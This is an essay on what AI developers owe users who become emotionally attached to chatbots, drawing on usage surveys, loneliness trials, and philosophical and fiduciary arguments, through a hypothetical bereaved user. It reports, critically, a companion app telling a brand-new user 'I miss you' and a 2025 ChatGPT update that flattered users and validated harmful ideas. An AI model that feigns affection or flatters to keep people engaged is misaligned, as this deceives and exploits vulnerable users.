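# What developers owe people who become emotionally attached to AI systems, given how little is known about the effects

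## How AI systems become part of people's emotional lives

Some people become emotionally attached to AI systems that converse with them in ordinary language. They tell these systems about bereavements and quarrels, return to them for comfort, and sometimes come to see them as friends or partners. The systems are nearly always commercial products. A company decides how warm the replies sound, what the software keeps between conversations, and how long the service stays open, and those decisions can strengthen or weaken the attachment. Companies are already making these decisions for very large numbers of people, although nobody has yet been able to observe the effects of many years of such use.

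The first warning about emotional attachment to machines came in 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it despite this simple technique. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, notes that scholars still use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute human traits to machines.

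### Companions, assistants and developers

An AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a conversational system that its developer builds or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, helps with many tasks, such as homework and coding, and some people also use it for emotional support. Both now run mostly on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly.

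Companion apps make the relationship explicit. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, users can choose a companion's personality, write a backstory that serves as its "memories", and pay roughly $10 to $20 a month for more options. Replika's paid options have included making the companion a partner or spouse. Claire Boine, a law researcher, signed up to try the app and within two minutes received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?"

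People form close bonds even with general-purpose assistants. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people who had close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. Seventeen used ChatGPT and six used Character.AI, with some people using several systems. The researchers recruited people who already had such relationships, mainly through Chinese social media, so the study doesn't measure how common they are. But its findings show that a developer cannot rule out attachment by calling its product an assistant.

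The products may also be growing more alike. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Another language model scored them on a scale from 1 to 10, and scores rose by about 0.95 points a year.

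Here, "developer" means whoever controls how the system behaves towards users. Often that is a single company, but a companion app may run on another firm's model, in which case the firm that writes the persona and the firm that trained the model each control a part. Users choose what to type and adjust some settings, while the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, erase its memory, raise the price or close the service. Zhang and Xie describe the provider as a third party to the relationship, with no counterpart in an ordinary friendship. Some users have grieved when a provider used its control in these ways.

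### How a bond forms

Colin, a hypothetical user whose mother has died, asks a general-purpose assistant to draft a letter to her pension provider. He adds that he has not been sleeping. The assistant writes the letter, offers condolences and asks what his mother was like.

Colin answers the question. Over the next week he writes again after late shifts, when he would not ring his sister. At first he returns largely because the system replies at once, responds to what he has just written, and never sounds bored. Few friends could keep this up, and Colin would feel guilty asking them to. Cheong and colleagues ran a workshop on emotional reliance with thirteen researchers, who thought constant attention and a non-judgmental tone were among the features most likely to produce it.

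The user then starts to disclose more. Psychologists have long held that people grow closer as each reveals more private things, and typing to a machine removes much of the embarrassment. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, with both warm and cold versions of the system. A relationship-seeking system can also offer "disclosures" of its own, which encourage the user to reveal as much in return.

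Memory lets an AI system draw on earlier conversations. When a reply in the third week mentions his sister by name, Colin no longer has to explain himself from the beginning, and he would lose that by switching to another product. How much memory adds to attachment is uncertain, since Kirk and colleagues found mostly null effects from giving a model access to past chats. Relationship-seeking versions of the model seemed personalised to people even without that access.

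A stable persona lets him treat all this as one continuing relationship. He encounters the same tone and turns of phrase each night, and begins to think of the system as having a character. Cheong and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which casual users were indifferent to changes of voice or tone, while the heaviest users wanted the personality to stay consistent. The people most exposed to a change are therefore a small part of the customer base, and their reactions may barely affect average satisfaction scores.

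By the fifth week, Colin saves up the day's annoyances to tell the assistant. This is emotional reliance, which means regularly turning to a system for comfort, company or reassurance. Such reliance may or may not be harmful. Colin may be sleeping better, and he may also be ringing his sister less. People can become attached even when they understand what the software is. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher who interviewed users of a companion app as it closed, told Scientific American that they understood perfectly well that the chatbot was not a person but still regarded their feelings about the connection as real.

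A developer cultivates reliance when its product's design foreseeably produces it, even unintentionally. Some developers do intend it, as with messages that lure people back to an app, but reliance can also be an unplanned result of training. Companies commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and people tend to rate warm responses highly. Participants in a workshop held by Cheong and colleagues saw instant response and emotional consistency as deliberate choices, but saw most of the training methods behind them as sources of unplanned side effects. Even people inside the company may therefore be unable to say whether Colin's developer meant him to come back every night, but it is much easier to establish whether the developer could have expected some people like him to do so.

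### How many people use AI this way

Many people besides Colin use AI for companionship or emotional support. Before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68% of this use, and products made for companionship for 5%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports lower figures for the United States, from a narrower question. In February 2026, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

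Figures for young people vary a great deal, and the surveys behind them cover different groups. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed a national sample of teenagers for Pew in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues included young adults and asked about advice in moments of distress. They found that 63.3% of those who had sought it from a chatbot had told nobody. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes children as young as nine. Among those who discuss feelings or personal problems with AI, one in four sometimes feel that it understands them better than most people do. The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) draws on more than 5,500 students at schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so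 its sample is large but not a random sample of the country.

| Source | Young people in the US | Dates of survey | Type of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Ages 12–21 | November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
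| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17 who use AI | March 2026 | Discuss feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| The Jed Foundation | Middle and high school students | October 2025–April 2026 | Use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from wording. A teenager who asks a chatbot whether a failed chemistry test will ruin her grades has used AI while stressed, but might never describe that as emotional support. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much definitions alone can change a figure by sorting 620,699 ChatGPT conversations with a classifier. The share was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable person sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, about 23 times as high,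 when they counted every conversation that touched on mental health. In a check against human readers, a third of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, but an error of that size doesn't explain the gap.

Surveys also measure how many people have emotional conversations with AI, while conversation logs measure what share of all conversations are emotional. If one in thirty of Colin's conversations is an emotional one about his mother, a survey counts him as a "yes", but only about 3% of his logged conversations count as emotional. Even when a developer reports that a tiny share of conversations are emotional, millions of people may be having them.

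### How researchers measure effects

Knowing how many people confide in AI doesn't tell us how it affects them. In an observational study, researchers record what people choose to do and look for patterns. Common Sense Media, for example, found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Lonely children may seek out AI, or heavy use may crowd out better ways of coping. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

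A bigger sample does not show whether emotional problems lead people to AI or AI use worsens those problems. According to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5*, 57.7% of students who sought emotional support from AI had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest. Following the same people over time helps because it shows which came first. In one such study of Chinese adolescents, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), however, the psychologist Anne Maheux said that preliminary data suggest influence in both directions.

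In a randomised trial, Kirk and colleagues dealt with the problem by assigning 2,028 adults by chance to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely warm, and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked with the system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Lonely people were no more likely than others to be assigned to the warm groups, so any later difference between groups that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version or the topic. But these conditions were artificial, whereas Colin chose his assistant, uses it at one in the morning and has no set date to stop.

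After the four weeks, participants who had discussed emotional topics scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who had discussed politics. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a 0.06 drop moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile, which is a very small change. But because this is an average, a few people could have changed a lot.

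The 95% confidence interval, a measure of the estimate's precision, ran from 0.11 SD lower to 0.01 SD lower. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This interval barely excludes zero, so the true difference may be close to zero. The interval accounts only for chance error, and because the trial lasted four weeks, it doesn't apply to effects after years of use.

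### Risk and deep uncertainty

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A motor insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but it can estimate the crash rate from past accidents and set premiums. Similarly, if a developer knew that one user in 1,000 would become seriously isolated within a year, it could expect 2,000 cases among two million users and weigh them against the good the service does and the cost of prevention.

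No one has that first figure for Colin. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so in late 2026 nobody has used it for much longer than four years. Replika dates from 2017, but its early versions lacked today's language models, so experience with them may be a poor guide. The products also keep changing while researchers study them. People disagree about what to count, too. Colin's sister might see his calling less often as withdrawal, while he might feel he had stopped being a burden to her. Participants in the workshop run by Cheong and colleagues feared that years with an endlessly patient listener would make people less tolerant of friction with one another, but there is no agreed way to measure that loss, and it might not be visible for a decade.

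The long-term effects of attachment to AI systems are deeply uncertain, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or even on what the outcomes are. Multiplying the probability of harm by the number of users doesn't help when one expert puts that probability at zero, another puts it at one in a hundred, and a third expects a net benefit. But developers can predict that some users will become attached, and their own choices affect how many do and how strongly. What can we reasonably ask of a developer who can foresee the attachment but not its long-term effects?

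## Working out what is owed and why

Suppose Colin has now talked to his assistant every night for five months. He sleeps better than he did after the funeral, and he rings his sister about half as often. Nobody knows how five years of this would affect him. What the developer owes him in the meantime depends on where its obligations come from, and philosophers and lawyers have given four main answers. Under one, the developer owes Colin honesty and little else until somebody shows that the product hurts people. Under the other three, it already has further duties to him, even if he is perfectly well.

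### Respect for adult choice

The least demanding answer begins with Colin's right to run his own life:

1. Competent adults may decide for themselves what to confide in, even when other people find the choice sad or foolish.
2. A company wrongs an adult customer only if it deceives him or exposes him to harm that somebody has demonstrated.
3. Attachment to a piece of software is not in itself a harm.
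4. So a developer owes its adult users honesty and safety from proven harm, and no more.

The philosopher John Danaher argues that such attachments can be good. In a 2017 essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute, he described soldiers in Iraq who gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. Danaher distinguished friendships that people value for their usefulness or pleasure from the kind Aristotle prized most, in which friends share values and improve each other's character. Critics argue that no robot can meet that ideal, which requires mutual concern, honesty, equality and a varied life together. Danaher's main reply is that an attachment to a robot can be good without meeting it. Playing tennis with someone can be fun even if he is lying about his job and his family. Colin can likewise get real comfort from something that could never be his friend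 in Aristotle's sense.

Danaher also doubted that robot companionship would undermine human friendship. Someone who depends on a relative for daily care is hardly that relative's equal, and having a robot take over some of the care might let them be friends again.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he made the bolder claim that robots could plausibly be friends even in the ideal sense. He argued that we cannot look inside other people's minds, so we judge our friends by how consistently they behave, and a machine that behaved as well would deserve the same judgement. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes this argument and criticises a related one by Jecker, another defender, for assuming that AI can be caring and kind, which is the point in dispute. A developer can also train a model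 to write caring sentences whether or not the model cares, so the same words are weaker evidence of care from a chatbot than from Colin's sister. This does not undermine Danaher's modest claim about comfort and pleasure.

Sven Nyholm is more cautious. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank considered three things people commonly want from love: a good match, a partner who values them as individuals, and a steadfast commitment. They concluded that mutual love with an advanced robot was unlikely but not impossible. Nyholm told the University of Michigan that people value commitment partly because the other person could choose to leave. A program that its maker has set up to stay doesn't choose to stay. If he is right, a developer can honestly sell Colin company but not devotion. Even the least demanding account therefore limits what a companion app may advertise.

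The demand for proof is harder to defend because ordinary negligence law requires less. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that people must take reasonable care to avoid injuries they can reasonably foresee. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) extends this duty of care to AI developers, comparing them to a food manufacturer, which must take precautions against poisoning its customers even if no one has fallen ill yet. Defenders of adult choice could require that harm be foreseeable rather than proven and keep the rest of their argument, but informed people disagree about which harms are foreseeable when long-term effects are deeply uncertain.

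Another difficulty is that the developer helps to produce the choice it claims to respect. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that emotional dependence reduces people's ability to make free and informed decisions, and that what users click on or rate highly is a poor guide to what they would want on reflection. Colin's nightly visits show that he wants to come back, but he may want to partly because of how the developer trained the system.

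A defender can answer that everything people love shapes what they want. Joining a choir changes how a person wants to spend their evenings, but nobody concludes that they have lost the ability to choose. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats attachment as proof of incapacity, but it is a much weaker defense of a developer that tests hundreds of farewell messages to find the one that best keeps people from logging off.

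Usually only the developer has the conversation logs that could help prove harm. If its duties begin only when somebody proves harm, it has an incentive never to look for it. Defenders of this rule can add a duty to investigate, but the developer would then have to act before there was any proof, which their original argument ruled out.

### Wrongful illusion

Some critics object to Colin's comfort because of its source. They argue roughly as follows:

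1. Much of the value of care lies in the fact that somebody really cares.
2. A conversational system cares about nobody.
3. A developer that makes the system act as though it cares draws people into an illusion.
4. It is wrong to draw people into such an illusion, even one they enjoy.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an early version of this case in a 2002 article about robot dogs. He argued that owners can benefit much from a robot pet only if they systematically delude themselves about what it is. Because he thought people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, he concluded that designing robots that encourage the delusion is unethical. Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers at MIT for decades, worries more about the effect on people. A machine can perform empathy without having lived a human life, and she thinks people who settle for this performance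 may come to expect less from one another.

Jaime Banks's interviewees knew very well that their companions were software. But knowing this may not change how a conversation feels, because, as Manzini and colleagues point out, people perceive human qualities in machines largely involuntarily.

Even so, people can have feelings for something without believing anything false about it. Filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented, and the screenwriter hasn't lied to them. The charge of deception fits particular statements much better than warmth in general. Replika told Claire Boine, a brand-new user, "I miss you." That was false, and the app's developer could have prevented it. It is less clear what honesty would require when an assistant asks Colin what his mother was like.

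Grace Helton argues in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026) that friends care about each other for the other's own sake, and that a language model can neither give nor receive such care, however passionately the human feels. This version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief. In a companion piece, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton adds that relationships with AI which mimic friendship in a certain way are bad in themselves, whatever their consequences. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius also treats mutual care as crucial to the ideal friendship, but a relationship could fall short of that ideal and still be a friendship. Ryland argues in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that friendship comes in degrees and that people can in theory already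 have some degree of it with a social robot, so on that view calling the robot a friend need not be deceptive.

Even if Helton is right and something about Colin's evenings is bad in itself, it doesn't follow that the developer wrongs him by providing them, any more than a publisher wrongs the readers of a bad novel. The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that a company that profits from an illusion is using the people who experience it. Critics also have to say what Colin should do at one in the morning, when the alternative may be talking to nobody. Sparrow and a co-author argue in *Against Imaginary Friends* (2026) that digital companions hide the structural causes of social isolation. That gives governments a reason to act on those causes, but it doesn't tell Colin what to do in the meantime.

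Taken strictly, this account would forbid simulated affection today, before anyone has measured its effects. That is a large demand to base on contested views about minds and friendship, and someone who shares Danaher's views has no reason to accept it.

### Cultivated reliance

In March 2026 Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, offered an argument that doesn't depend on what the machine is. Debates about whether AI can be a friend, Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), have overlooked the question of who controls the relationship. He sets out three conditions that ordinary personal relationships meet:

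- Independence: each party's contributions come from within the relationship, and no outsider specifies them.
- Non-Control: no outsider can decide or alter at will how either party behaves in it.
- Non-Substitutability: no outsider can replace, rebuild or remove either party while the relationship formally continues.

Colin's relationship with his sister passes these tests easily. Her upbringing shaped her temper, but it is now her own. Her employer can set her hours but can't change her personality. A stranger who had read all her old letters couldn't take her place as his sister. The assistant fails each test because its developer sets its tone and limits, can change them overnight, and can put a new model behind the same chat history.

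Lange thinks a nanny is not in the same position as the assistant, even though parents define her duties and can dismiss her. Parents who dislike her temperament have to hire someone else, whereas a developer can edit the assistant's temperament directly.

Lange calls the developer's position "Unilateral Relationship Revision Power". A company has this power when it can change how a system behaves from outside the relationship, and the user cannot hold the company to account by talking to the system. He illustrates it with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a hidden Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, confronting Christian would not make Cyrano answer for those words. Similarly, if Colin complains to his assistant that it has turned cold, the people who changed it are not part of the conversation.

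Lange doesn't think that such power is wrong by itself. His argument adds a claim about what the company encourages users to expect:

1. Anyone who intentionally leads others to rely on them takes on obligations concerning that reliance, whatever the contract says.
2. Developers build companions so that users come to expect commitment, safety in confiding, and someone who will answer for how the companion treats them.
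3. While the developer keeps its power of revision, nobody inside the relationship can meet those expectations.
4. So designing such a product is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a weighty moral reason against it which other reasons may outweigh.

Lange's main example is a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. The client tells her about his fears and his family and begins to count on her. She can't then tell him that she never formally promised anything and that he chose to trust her. If her firm wrote the scripts, planned the follow-up calls and taught her how to create intimacy, it has obligations too, because it designed the system that produced the reliance, knew that it would, and profited. A line in the contract denying any special relationship wouldn't cancel those obligations, and Lange applies the same reasoning to a chatbot's terms of service.

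Lange then supposes that the firm pays fair compensation, gives notice of changes and honours every contract, but still encourages deep personal reliance and keeps the power to reassign the adviser whenever it likes. He holds that something is still wrong, even if no client loses money, because the firm has created expectations that its structure cannot guarantee. The developer of an AI companion could likewise commit this wrong without ever releasing a harmful update.

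Lange answers the familiar objection that users know they are talking to an AI. He says their expectations come from the design of the interaction, not from their beliefs about what the system is. Someone who knows she is talking to software may still come to count on it after it has remembered what she told it and responded with sympathy for months. He adds that developers design companions specifically to keep this knowledge from governing how people engage with them.

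The other objection is that novelists do this too, since they control their characters completely and readers grow attached to them. Lange agrees that novelists have this control. But a novel doesn't reply, and its author doesn't build norms of commitment and confiding through a long exchange with one reader. Readers may be heartbroken when a character dies, but they have no reason to feel that the character broke a commitment to them.

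The answer about novelists is convincing, but the answer about knowledge is only partly convincing. Lange uses "expectation" to mean a claim on someone's conduct, not a prediction. But the adviser's client has a claim on her because she could have done what she led him to expect. No company can make software into a committed friend, and a user who understands this has a weak claim to one. He has a much better claim to things the company could provide, such as a warning before it rewrites the persona, or a product without lines like "I'll always be here for you" when the company may soon close it. The argument is therefore strongest as a reason for developers to meet the expectations their designs create or stop creating them.

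The same power also protects users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering and more likely to validate harmful ideas, and it was able to undo the change within days because it controlled the model. Lange allows that there may be good reasons to keep this power, but concludes that the company would still owe users something in return. He proposes outside constraints such as independent review, notice periods and help when a service ends.

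Colin's case is less clear-cut than a companion app user's, because nobody built his assistant to be his confidant. Lange extends the argument to general-purpose assistants through what he calls "constructive cultivation". If a developer has reason to expect people will use its assistant as a companion and does nothing to redirect them, the moral reason still applies, but with less force. The developer must then either design the assistant to withdraw from that role or accept the obligations of allowing it. The argument doesn't cover someone who runs a companion on their own computer and controls its settings, because no outsider holds the power.

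### Fiduciary duty

The law calls people like the financial adviser fiduciaries. A fiduciary has discretion over another person's interests and must serve those interests and not their own, as trustees and lawyers must. Balkin (2015) proposed treating many online companies as "information fiduciaries". Clients trust doctors and lawyers because they lack the knowledge to check the work, and the professionals encourage that trust. Balkin reasoned that online companies similarly invite trust while keeping their operations secret, so they should owe users similar, though perhaps more limited, duties over users' data. Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) bases the argument on people's growing dependence on these companies and their vulnerability to them.

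Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, from August 2026, applies the idea more narrowly, to AI assistants that people use over long periods:

1. A person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, in words or by conduct, to act in another's interest, when the other reasonably relies on this.
2. Developers have continuing discretion over matters central to users' welfare, and users can neither inspect nor control what they do.
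3. A developer that designs an assistant to show attentiveness, constancy and concern undertakes, through that design, to act for the user.
4. So the developer owes users the fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

The undertaking is essential because discretion alone doesn't make someone a fiduciary. Employers have a great deal of discretion over their employees' welfare, but the law doesn't normally treat them as fiduciaries.

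Under the duty of loyalty, a developer may make money but may not let its interest in keeping users engaged shape the system at their expense. Lange compares a developer that does this to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict. Fiduciaries must remove such a conflict if they can and otherwise keep it from affecting their decisions. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who decide how the system treats people, but he doubts this is enough while developers train systems to raise the same engagement measures that bring in revenue.

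The duty of care includes a duty to find out whether users are being harmed. Colin reads one conversation at a time and may not notice a change that takes months. The developer can compare many users' records and see patterns that no single user could. Lange argues that a developer that could detect accumulating harm but doesn't look has already breached its duty, even if nobody turns out to have been hurt. In the same way, an inspector who never visits a bridge has failed at the job even if the bridge stands.

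Lange limits this duty to what is reasonable, with independent reviewers checking any claim that monitoring would cost too much. A developer may restrict what it can see to protect privacy, but not to stay ignorant. He also concedes that a company gains more power over users when it watches them more closely.

Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both when they start using the system and when something important changes. A general warning at sign-up isn't enough if the system is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users because training rewarded their approval. People forget such warnings or assume the current conversation is an exception, so the system also has to be candid in what it tells them.

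Good faith concerns the reasons for a change. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes users will be better off. The developer expects to lose business, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, because users signed up for an assistant and never authorised the company to reshape it around its own idea of their good, even if that idea is correct. Developers may make changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, provided those are their real reasons. On this point the most demanding of the four accounts agrees with the least demanding, and both would protect Colin from a company that wanted to improve him.

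Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, criticized Balkin's proposal, using Facebook as their main case. In their summary for a symposium on the article, they argue that directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Unlike doctors, who need sensitive information to treat patients, Facebook doesn't need large amounts of personal data to connect people. Clients normally understand and approve the core terms of a fiduciary relationship, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen also fear that a reassuring legal label would replace stronger reforms aimed at these companies' business model and market power.

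Some of this applies poorly to Colin's assistant. It can't respond to his grief unless he tells it about his mother, so disclosure is part of the service, as it is with a doctor. A company that charges for subscriptions also has less need to please advertisers. But it still earns more the longer people stay, and few users know how a developer trains its model. Lange acknowledges the risk that companies will use fiduciary language to claim compliance while changing little. He replies to the broader critique by limiting his account to extended use of AI assistants and offering it as an addition to regulation.

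Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, disputes Khan and Pozen's claim about divided loyalties. Their objection rests on Delaware law, but that law requires directors to act within the law and makes them liable if they intentionally cause the company to break its obligations, even for profit. If the law gave users fiduciary protection, directors would have to respect it before pursuing returns, and Tuch notes that financial firms already work under similar duties. But his reply depends on the law creating the duty, and the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under common law. A moral duty alone doesn't give directors the same legal justification for putting users before returns, so the conflict Khan and Pozen describe remains in practice wherever legislators haven't acted.

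The weakest step in Lange's argument is probably the claim that the company undertook to look after Colin's interests. Colin asked for help with a letter to a pension provider, and a polite, sympathetic answer seems a thin basis for that claim. Lange replies that fiduciary law recognises undertakings by conduct. He says the strength of the undertaking depends on what a system is for, and increases with how much it invites people to disclose and how long its developer means them to use it. He thinks a general-purpose assistant passes the threshold through ordinary use when someone has used it for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal context. That would make most large AI companies fiduciaries. Under the rule that a company must stop an activity if it can't remove or neutralise a conflict of interest, many current products could then be ruled out without any evidence that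 they hurt people. Readers who find that implausible will want to weaken the claim about undertakings.

Manzini and colleagues make a more modest claim. They think the moral reasons behind doctors' and therapists' duties also apply to developers when people come to depend on a system for essential needs, though they don't argue that the duties themselves apply directly. In their example, a visually impaired person turns down a support programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, that person is worse off than if it had never existed. Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers should at least reduce the harm when a service ends. They also think developers should either have the competence to meet the needs they take on, for instance by working with experts, or not try to meet them.

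### What professional codes add

Therapists have long worked with people who confide in them and grow attached, and their ethics codes turn general duties into rules. The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code covers three situations that developers also face.

Psychologists working in a new field, where no recognised standards of training exist yet, must still take reasonable steps to make sure that their work is competent and to protect people from harm. This rule applies almost unchanged to AI developers. A developer can't excuse itself by saying that nobody knows how to run an AI companion for ten million people, because the rule covers that situation.

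The code also restricts multiple relationships, in which a psychologist has a second role in a client's life, such as employer or business partner. Psychologists must avoid only those that could reasonably impair their judgement or risk exploiting or harming the client. A companion app's developer can't avoid being both the source of the confidant and a seller, but therapists charge fees too. The test of whether one role corrupts the other still applies to developers. If a companion tells a grieving user that it would love to talk longer and then offers him the premium plan, the developer is using the confidant to make the sale.

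The rules on ending treatment are the least easy to apply to developers. Psychologists must end therapy when the client clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it, and they normally prepare the client and suggest other help first. A developer paid by the month has an incentive to keep people using its service. It also never agreed on a goal with Colin, so there is no point at which his treatment is complete. A company can still prepare people before it withdraws a service and point them to alternatives. Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers also borrow from therapists' norms, which combine friendliness with steps to keep an emotional distance.

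The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. The code calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it at all. The code also tells those in charge to take care when they remove features on which people still depend, and to help users move to something else. This rule was written mainly with productivity and quality of work in mind, but it applies equally well to a bereaved man who talks to an AI system every night.

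A therapist with thirty clients may see from a client's face that he is getting worse, but a developer with two million users can't know each of them. The developer might, however, discover patterns that no single therapist could see, such as that people who write after midnight tend to stop mentioning their friends by the fourth month. A duty to study patterns across users therefore has to partly replace individual clinical judgement.

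The bigger gap is enforcement. A licensing board can stop a psychologist from practising, but a member expelled from the ACM can still write software. Both codes also address individuals, whereas in a large company one team writes the persona, another trains the model and a third sets the revenue targets. Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the matter it concerns, and parties who share control share the duty. But companies have no licence to lose, so they must either accept these duties voluntarily or be held to them by law.

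Of the four accounts, cultivated reliance makes the fewest disputed assumptions, at least in its modest form. It requires only the ordinary idea that people who invite reliance must take some responsibility for it, not a theory of friendship or a new legal status. In practice, the accounts overlap considerably. Most of the duties that hold without evidence of harm restrict the company's own conduct, but the company needs evidence that Colin is at risk before restricting him for his own good.

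| Duty of the developer | Main source | Does it depend on evidence of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users the truth about the system | All four accounts | No |
| Avoid simulating affection | Wrongful illusion | No, but it depends on disputed views about minds and friendship |
| Avoid inviting expectations the company will not meet | Cultivated reliance; candour | No |
| Keep engagement targets from shaping the system at users' expense | Loyalty | No |
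| Find out whether users are coming to harm | Care; ACM code | No, though early signs of harm are a reason to look harder |
| Give notice of important changes, with reasons | Candour; cultivated reliance | No |
| Avoid reshaping the system around the company's own idea of users' good | Good faith | No |
| Help people when a service ends | Manzini and colleagues; both professional codes | No, but it depends on evidence that people rely on the service |
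| Protect users from a particular harm | Respect for adult choice; care | Yes: proof on the strictest view, reasonable foresight in negligence law |
| Limit an adult's use for that person's own good | Care, against respect for adult choice | Yes, and the evidence must be strong |

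## Judging the evidence on average effects

A developer that wants to limit Colin's use for his own good needs strong evidence that the use is bad for people like him. Nobody can observe the same year of his life both with and without the assistant, so researchers compare groups of people and estimate an average effect, meaning how much better or worse off a group is, on average, than it would have been without the product. An average can hide large gains and losses, but it is still useful because a developer sets most of its rules for everyone at once.

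By late 2026, several teams had run loneliness trials lasting days or weeks. The only studies covering a full year of use are observational.

### Relief after a conversation

The best-supported finding is that talking to a warm chatbot makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. After a single 15-minute conversation, a bot told to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest (Knowledge at Wharton, *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?*). If people had felt better only because they had taken a break, the useless bot should have helped too.

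The researchers then had people talk to the empathetic bot every day for a week. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes the benefit as acute rather than durable, because people kept getting relief through the week but it did not accumulate from one session to the next. That relief matters, but we can't tell from this result whether people will be lonelier months later.

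Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the relief accumulates over two weeks. Their trial, which beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises, involved 296 students in their first semester. Each student texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the chatbot group finished just as lonely as the journal writers, although their mood did improve right after each exchange, which fits the earlier result.

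The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people also need the chance to give support.

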